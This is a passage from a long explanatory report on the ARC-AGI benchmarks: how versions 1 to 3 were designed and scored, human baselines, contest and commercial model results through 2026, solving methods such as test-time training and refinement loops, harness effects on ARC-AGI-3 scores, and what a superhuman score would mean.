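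ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, omits every earlier evaluation task that an entry solved in 2020, according to ARC Prize's list of changes. Its new tasks often combine several rules or make each step depend on the one before. In some, how a rule applies depends on the context. For example, the falling-cells puzzle could be made harder by adding a coloured frame that determines whether the cells fall or rise, and a key in the corner that gives each colour a replacement. Longer rules are much harder to find by blind search. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step programs but 100 million four-step programs.

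Existing systems scored much lower on version 2. On the two semi-private sets, o3 at its medium setting fell from 53% on version 1 to 3.0% on version 2, the ARChitects' system from 56% to 2.5%, and the 2020 winner from 17% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. After three months of work on Python-writing systems for version 2, the Trelis team scored 1.67%.

People also found it harder. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions, with $5 for each task solved. The testers solved 62% of the test grids they attempted and spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each. Their results had no clear relationship with their occupation or their experience with mathematics or programming. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. That is plausible, but self-rated skill at puzzles didn't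 predict the results either, so the questionnaire may have been a poor measure.

A task went into the evaluation sets only if at least two testers solved at least part of it. The foundation's leaderboard therefore lists a human panel at 100%, although nobody is known to have solved the whole set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* estimates from the published charts that the average tester solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks, while Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives a human average of 60%. The two-person bar is fairly low. If only one person in nine could solve a task, a group of nine testers would still include two or more who solved it about 26% of the time. However, the payment scheme encouraged testers to skip hard tasks, so they could probably have done better with more patience.

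### From noise to above 90%

NVARC, a two-person team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest by solving 24.03% of the private tasks at $0.20 per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Commercial models, which don't have to run on the contest's hardware, were already scoring higher. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. Later that month, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks by running GPT-5.2 in a harness, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

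By July 2026 the best commercial models scored above 90% on both versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, which only matched earlier top scores. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's model also passed 90% on both, at a negligible cost per task. Nineteen months earlier, scoring 88% on the easier version had cost about $20,000 per task. This drop in cost suggests that the newer models find the rules with far less searching, although the cost per task excludes what developers spent on training.

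Contest entries took longer to catch up because they must run offline on four modest graphics processors, with twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won by solving 91.25% of the private tasks, and that three other teams also passed the 85% target, according to results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that the system used open-source AI and that 3,543 teams took part.

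### Practice on artificial puzzles

The thousand or so public tasks are too few to train a large network well, so most strong contest teams generate more. A short program can produce any number of examples of one known rule, such as falling cells. To get new rules, some researchers ask a language model to write the programs. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026).

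Nguyen and Trinh tested whether more training on artificial tasks would improve the released NVARC model. They generated 12,000 rules and about 96,000 tasks, and rejected any task that a simple shortcut could solve, such as swapping two colours. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no model trained on the artificial tasks scored higher.

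The result counts against the simplest version of the worry about generated puzzles, because a large supply of new rules in the right format was not enough to raise the score. But it doesn't show that artificial puzzles are useless. The NVARC model had already been trained on millions of samples, and the new puzzles were not very similar to ARC. Outputs had the same shape as inputs in 10% of the new puzzles' pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The gain from real tasks was also small, and repeated runs of the same system varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

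### Training on the puzzle itself

Practice prepares a model for ARC in general, while test-time training adapts it to one puzzle. The ARChitects used the method in 2024 and NVARC built on their design. For the falling-cells task, it would go roughly like this:

1. The system makes practice problems out of the examples. It hides the output of the second example and treats the first as the only demonstration, then does the reverse.
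2. It makes altered copies. A square can be rotated and reflected in eight ways, so two practice problems become 16, and exchanging colours produces many more. In some copies the cells fall sideways, but the rule is still consistent within each copy.
3. It trains the model briefly on all of these. To save time, it adjusts only a comparatively small set of added parameters.
4. The adapted model generates candidate outputs for the real test input, and abandons any partly drawn grid that becomes too improbable.
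5. The system checks how probable the model finds each candidate in several rotated and recoloured views of the puzzle, and submits the best two.

The last step helps because the model should find a correct answer likely in every view. Suppose it gives a wrong grid probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in three views, and the right grid 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The wrong grid scores higher in the first view, but multiplying across the views gives 0.01 for the wrong grid and 0.08 for the right one. The solver in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) also combines scores across views this way.

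In Chollet's terms, test-time training counts as skill acquisition because the system starts without a solver for the puzzle and builds one from a few examples. However, it has already been trained on millions of samples, so its total experience is large.

### Propose, check and revise

The other main method leaves the model unchanged and improves a written solution. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and consider it the main theme of progress in 2025. A language model proposes a program for the puzzle, and the harness runs it on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. If the model first proposed copying each column's colour to the bottom row, the check would show that the program's output for the second example had one 4 instead of two. The model would then revise the program, and the loop would repeat until the program solved every example.

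Passing the check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A program that moves each colour as one piece would pass the check on both examples but get the test wrong.

Jeremy Berman's system writes its programs as plain English instructions, while Eric Pang's writes them in Python and builds up a library of reusable parts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's at 79.6% on version 1 and 29.4% on version 2, and Pang's at 77.1% and 26.0%. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

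Reasoning models do something similar in their written working, often questioning a rule and trying another. On one version 1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and the Deep Think version used 138,000, so the extra checking isn't always necessary, though it helps on average. Nguyen and Trinh cite the foundation's measurements of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 22.8% on version 2 at low effort and 42.4% at very high effort. If fluid intelligence is defined as the gain from thinking, this model's would be about 20 points.

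These methods work together. Under contest limits, Nguyen and Trinh raised the same model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing its time better and having it write a program after each answer that could be checked against the examples. Their best system, a larger model with a tool for checking programs, scored 56.67% in November 2026, more than twice the winning score of 2025 but far below the scores that won prizes a few weeks later.

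### Was this fluid reasoning?

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues make the deliberately modest claim that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". They mean that the models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they know, which earlier language models mostly couldn't do. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the first version of ARC was designed to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. A system that passes such a test has some fluid intelligence, but the score doesn't measure how much.

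Chollet and colleagues also think that knowledge of ARC has inflated the scores. They describe this as a kind of overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) that a held-out test set doesn't catch. As with generated matrix puzzles, a model that has practised on many similar public tasks only has to adapt a little to solve the hidden ones. Models had plenty to practise on, since version 2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next version.

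Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's harness gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data in training, which is hardly surprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019. Knowing the colour code doesn't help much in finding a new rule, though. The foundation admits that it can't measure how much the familiarity helped, or tell whether any developer trained on ARC data on purpose.

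A better test would rewrite the hidden tasks in an unfamiliar form, such as invented symbols on a hexagonal board, and check whether models' scores fall much further than people's. The shuffled-alphabet test used the same design.

Human reasoning also depends on knowledge to some extent, contrary to the foundation's broader conclusion that AI reasoning is tied to the model's knowledge and human reasoning is not. Lessons in strategy improved children's scores on Raven's test, and people who solve ARC puzzles rely on concepts they have had since early childhood. People may be able to reason further beyond what they know than AI models can, but that is a difference of degree.

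### Solvers that know almost nothing else

Several small systems show how much of ARC a machine can solve without general knowledge. Chollet and colleagues describe two that won paper prizes in 2025, CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a somewhat larger network. Case and Danger's AlexNot has no neural network. For comparison, the NVARC model has about 4 billion parameters.

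| System | Parameters | Training before it meets the puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC tasks | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | ARC tasks and altered copies | 76% | 17% |
| AlexNot | No network | None, but people wrote its basic concepts | Not reported | 13% |

CompressARC is the most interesting of these for the question of recall, because it has never seen another puzzle that it could be remembering. It starts each puzzle with random settings, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and looks for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. Its designers did build some symmetries into the network, but by Chollet's formula it still gets a lot out of very little experience. A sceptic could reply that if such a small network can solve a fifth of version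 1, those puzzles can't demand much intelligence. Version 2 seems to have removed most of them, since CompressARC scores 4% on it, which the benchmark's designers regard as within noise.

AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. It keeps a varied population of candidate programs, alters and recombines them, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers for core concepts to guide the search. It assembles its rules from parts, whereas BETTERAVEN started with a list of complete rules. Its score of 13.33% is equivalent to 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, at about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this to the top private scores of 2025, but the comparison favors AlexNot because they could look at the public tasks while building it.

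They also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as a sign that symbolic and neural methods work better together. But Nguyen and Trinh got an average of 28.96% from the released NVARC model alone, and a difference of under three points is not much more than the usual variation between runs.

After about four hours of training and testing on a single graphics processor, Cognizant's network scored 76%, the same as the o3 preview at its cheaper setting. But the two results come from different task sets, and contestants have generally found the public one easier. The network's score fell to 17% on version 2, which suggests that it had learned to handle simple rules much better than combinations of them. Networks of that size can probably do better. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch,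 had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. At least for small models, the knowledge that raises ARC scores therefore seems to be mostly familiarity with this kind of puzzle, as we would expect from the foundation's account of overfitting.

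## What changed when the test became games without instructions?

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 show the solver everything needed to find the rule. The solver also knows that there is a rule and what kind of answer to give. In most unfamiliar situations, people have to look for the evidence themselves and decide what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests both abilities with 135 small video games that come without instructions. At launch, every model tested scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a hidden set of the games with one harness and 62.7% with another.

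### What the player has to work out

The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that a model receives the grid as numbers from 0 to 15, one per cell. On each turn the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though a game may allow only some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The official prompt at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It did not explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

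In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, and also has to guess that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require:

- Exploration: trying out moves to get information, such as what each key does.
- Modelling: turning those observations into general rules that predict what other moves will do.
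- Goal-setting: working out what to aim for, such as the pattern in the corner.
- Planning and execution: finding a series of moves that reaches the goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

The grid puzzles mainly tested modelling.

The games rely on the same core knowledge as the puzzles. They contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of real things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A program that pressed buttons at random was not supposed to beat any level after the tutorial more than once in 10,000 tries.

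Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 form a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the foundation's contest. The designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public ones would help less.

### How the score works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. For each level that the model completes,

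level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 gets 100%. One that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% was too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. In official runs, though, the foundation stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

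Later levels count for more. In this invented game with five levels, each level's weight is its number:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 250 / 15, or 16.7%, although the model completed four of the five levels. The total score is the average over all games. A low RHAE can therefore mean that a model played slowly, got stuck, or both.

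RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, so a model is not penalized for thinking longer between moves. It roughly measures how much experience of a game the player needs, one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula. It does not account for priors, which are the other term, or for computing power.

The foundation changed two of the scoring rules on 14 April 2026, about three weeks after the launch, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. It changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human player to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient player partly measured luck. The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that fast play on one level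 can make up for slow play on another. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The higher cap still applies. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both give the maximum as 115%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can score more than 100%.

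### How well people do

The baseline comes from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of roughly ten people completed every level.

This is what the foundation means when it calls the games 100% solvable by humans. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. All ten people who tried the public game r11l completed it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did. Across the 25 public games, the published counts add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

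The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. A person would therefore score 100% by finishing every level at a typical pace for those who finish it, which is considerably better than the average tester did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

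The comparison "100% for humans, below 1% for AI" used two different measures, as a forum user called momom2 pointed out. The first figure was the share of games that at least two people had solved, and the second was an efficiency score. The user also complained that the foundation had chosen its metric to guarantee high scores for people and punish anything below human level, and argued that the score in practice shows little more than whether a system matches the best human. That argument seems too strong, because the baseline is now a median and a system that takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline still gets about half marks.

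### From below 1% to 100%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. Scores stayed below 1% until at least May and then rose very quickly. These are the main results on the semi-private games:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
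| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory. Faisal gives both scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra in the standings of 4 December, but only the standard score for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, though it was presumably the adapter.

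Many models that do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 still do badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't carry over automatically. In the same list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles but 2.6% on the games, and a DeepSeek model scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on the games, while its Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

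### What went wrong in May

The foundation records every move, along with the model's reasoning where the developer makes it available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games played by the two models. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

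The most common error was identifying what a move did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these into a plan to copy the pattern by turning the bucket the right way and then dipping it, and it scored 0%.

The models' stored knowledge also interfered with their reasoning when they mistook the games for ones they knew. They interpreted what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other games, and wasted moves on tests that only made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout.

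Sometimes a model beat a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus got stuck because it kept to the same theory. It scored 2.04% for the whole game.

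When the models failed, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but did not commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 did not show its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis of its reasoning comes from separate runs in which it was asked to describe its thinking.

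### Rules written as symbols

Later models were much better at turning observations into rules. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human baseline.

GPT-6 Astra went further by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. For cd82, such a model might consist of a symbol for each direction the bucket can face and a rule for which part of the pattern each dip fills. The player could then test a plan against these rules without using any actions.

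Some researchers had already built this approach into the harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a game's rules as a program, periodically simplifies the program, and checks that it exactly reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. The foundation doesn't normally let models run code in official tests, so Astra probably had to apply its rules by reasoning alone.

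Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is especially impressive because the median excludes people who never finished the level. However, the testers were paid for solving games, not for using fewer actions, and pressing a key takes almost no effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its testers less than $20 per game.

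### What a model loses when the harness discards its reasoning

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score because the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed and a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Those games include a lot of written explanation, which makes them easier in one important way. But when OpenAI examined Sol's attempts, it found two problems with the harness.

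The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose a model playing the game cd82 has worked out over 20 moves that the bucket must face left before the next dip, and it turns the bucket. On the next turn, it can see its past moves and a brief note, perhaps "turn bucket", but not the reasoning behind them. It has to work out the game again from the grids, and it may come up with a different theory.

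The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so by the end the model's record no longer included the start of the level.

OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, summarizes the conversation when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model alone and should use the settings customers use.

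This also casts some doubt on the analysis from May. GPT-5.5 kept returning to theories it had already considered, as we would expect from a player that loses its reasoning after each move. Opus 4.7's firm but wrong theories are harder to explain this way.

Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones, although The Decoder reports that the first score beat the second. It isn't clear which set is easier, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper's description.

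### Why Astra has two scores

At launch, the foundation allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. Someone who has seen the public games can build their solutions into a harness, and someone who knows the format can add strategies that help only with games of this kind. In both cases, the score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

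In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet distinguished such harnesses from ordinary settings. He accepted settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the foundation clearly reports the settings and the cost.

The foundation now reports the two conditions separately. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. These are Astra's results at three levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

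| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move raised the score a lot and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The foundation's policy is to run each test only once, so the small differences in that column could be chance. This pattern fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work out the game again on every turn and so needs less reasoning per move.

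But Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should have left little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the rest of the record must matter a great deal too, perhaps because it includes earlier grids or because Astra wrote some of its analysis in its visible replies.

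Constantin's title goes too far, however. The harness made Astra's 99.9% possible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI tested it with the same two kinds of memory setting. Constantin is right to object to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

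Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch. That is a good reason to rely on the foundation's own measurements where they exist.

The Standard harness is better for comparing developers because it treats all models alike. But the adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human test, so it is better for comparing a model with people. The foundation writes that people and AI systems received identical information. This is true of the prompt and the list of available moves, but the human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness discards after every move. The Standard score therefore also measures how well a model writes notes for itself, a useful skill that the human test did not require.

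### Did the models learn to handle new games in general?

A high score on the public games is weak evidence of fluid intelligence. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95% with an agent that wrote 734 small programs across 25 games. The agent kept each game's history in an external log and looked up only the parts it needed. The research behind this design found that it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and WorldModeler, two specialised harnesses with similar scores. These systems show how to play the public games cheaply, but their scores don't establish how well they would do on games their designers could not see.

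The foundation tested this before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search its own history. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

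TR87 was not one of the three games that the researchers worked with, so the paper doesn't quite match The Decoder's report on the launch, which describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. If the researchers had not seen TR87 either, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. BP35's difficulty does not fully explain the failure, because at least ten of the 14 people who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels, though only two finished.

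Later results suggest that this kind of harness can generalize. In the foundation's 2026 contest, entries had to play hidden games offline, so they couldn't use the big commercial models. ARC Prize reports that the leader in June, Tufa Labs's entry, used a fairly small open model that played by writing and running Python, much like the Duke system. The team found that hand-made tools made the system worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from showing the model the board as a picture. Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%, and *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that Fields Model came second, 1.4 points behind.

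Scores on hidden games show that a system can handle games it hasn't seen, but they can't rule out heavy practice on similar games, which a developer could generate by the thousand. A model trained on such games might learn that a pattern in the corner is often the target, or that the first level usually introduces one mechanic. The designers varied the games to try to prevent this, but the format has been public since the 2025 previews.

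The researcher Guanghan Ning used Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, to test how far the gains extend. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although it had scored well above Anthropic's Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

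Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The scoring could account for some of the difference. Because RHAE squares the ratio of actions, a model that cuts its actions from four times the baseline to twice the baseline raises its score from 6.25% to 25%. If Witness doesn't use a similar formula, the same improvement in play would look smaller there. But scoring can't explain why Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and only tied with it on Witness, so that result is better evidence that some of Opus 5's gain was specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

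Ning compares this with the history of coding benchmarks, where models first mastered the tests developers paid most attention to, then became more broadly capable as researchers added harder cases. If he is right, the newest models should also do much better than Opus 5 on Witness. Running these models on Witness with their normal memory settings, alongside people playing the same games for the first time, would be a much stronger test than another score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

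## What would superhuman mean here, and how could a test show it?

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model plays at least about as efficiently as the human baseline, but not how much better it plays. To call the model superhuman, we would also have to say which people it outperforms, what resources each had, and whether its advantage extends beyond these games.

### Better than whom, with what, and at how many things?

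Definitions of a superhuman machine differ widely in whom they compare it with. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of a machine that could far surpass "any man however clever", so his standard was the best person in each field. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a later stage at which a machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Claims about benchmarks usually use a much lower standard. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, which was above the average tester's score as estimated in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* but far below the human panel's.

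The answer also depends on which resource the test holds equal. In this invented example, people and a machine learn a new card game to the same level of skill:

| | Rounds played | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 40 | 2 hours | $40 |
| Best of 1,000 people | 12 | 1 hour | $20 |
| Machine | 15 | 6 hours | $300 |

The machine is superhuman compared with a typical person, but not with the best one, if we count rounds, and it is worse than both if we count time or money. Comparing it with all 1,000 people together is harder. If each of them played one round and they pooled their notes, they might master the game within the hour, but they would have used 1,000 rounds.

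Rounds are the natural measure for Chollet's definition, which is about learning from little experience. But limiting experience doesn't limit computing power, and Case and Danger repeat Chollet's warning that brute force with unlimited resources could solve any task without intelligence. Anyone who bases a claim on rounds should therefore also report time and cost.

The remaining choice is how broad the ability must be. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, uses the term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below human level in others. Superhuman fluid intelligence would be narrower than superintelligence, because it is one ability, but it should still show up in many kinds of unfamiliar problem. In July 2026, Alberto was struck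 that GPT-5.6 Sol could work on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős but did badly on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, which the harness only partly explains.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

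A person who thought and worked 1,000 times faster would finish a 40-hour week's work in 2.4 minutes and would outscore other people on almost any timed test. But the extra speed wouldn't help them with a puzzle they could never solve at normal speed, however long they tried. Giving human test-takers as much time as they want removes most of a machine's advantage in speed.

Running many copies of a system helps more, if the copies work independently and someone can recognise the right answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 500 independent copies succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. However, copies that share the same training often make the same mistakes, and no number of copies can solve a problem that needs an idea none of them can have. Recognising the right answer among 500 is easy if a computer can check them, but hard for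 a problem such as how to end a war.

Fluid intelligence is closest to the quality form. The boundary isn't sharp, because speed and numbers can improve quality over time. AlphaGo's search, for example, produced games that improved the network's first guesses. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two. But in any given test, winning with 500 attempts shows something different from winning with one, so testers should report how many attempts the system made.

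### What beating the median tester means

GPT-6 Astra's best-known result is that it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize's human study had 458 participants, but the baseline for each level depends on the few who completed that level. If four people did, ARC Prize's scoring guide uses the third-best result as the baseline, so Astra could beat that and still finish behind two of them. Astra probably beat many of the best players too, since ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average.

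The comparison held only actions equal and ignored thinking time and cost. Constantin reports that, on the runs Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.66 times as fast with the Provider Adapter as with the Standard harness.

The benchmark's breadth is limited because all its games belong to one family. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and according to ASCII.jp it doesn't regard a near-perfect score on this benchmark as proof of that. The result supports the narrower but still remarkable claim that Astra is superhuman at these games in that it needs fewer actions than a typical first-time player who finishes them.

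The official score can't show much more than this. Without the caps on level and game scores, a player who used 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline on a level would score about 430%. momom2 is therefore right that the score can't measure superhuman performance, though researchers can still compare the recorded numbers of actions. That comparison is also limited, because every level has a shortest solution. If people typically take 40 actions and the shortest solution takes 18, no player can be more than about 2.2 times as efficient as they are, however intelligent it is.

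### Where human norms run out

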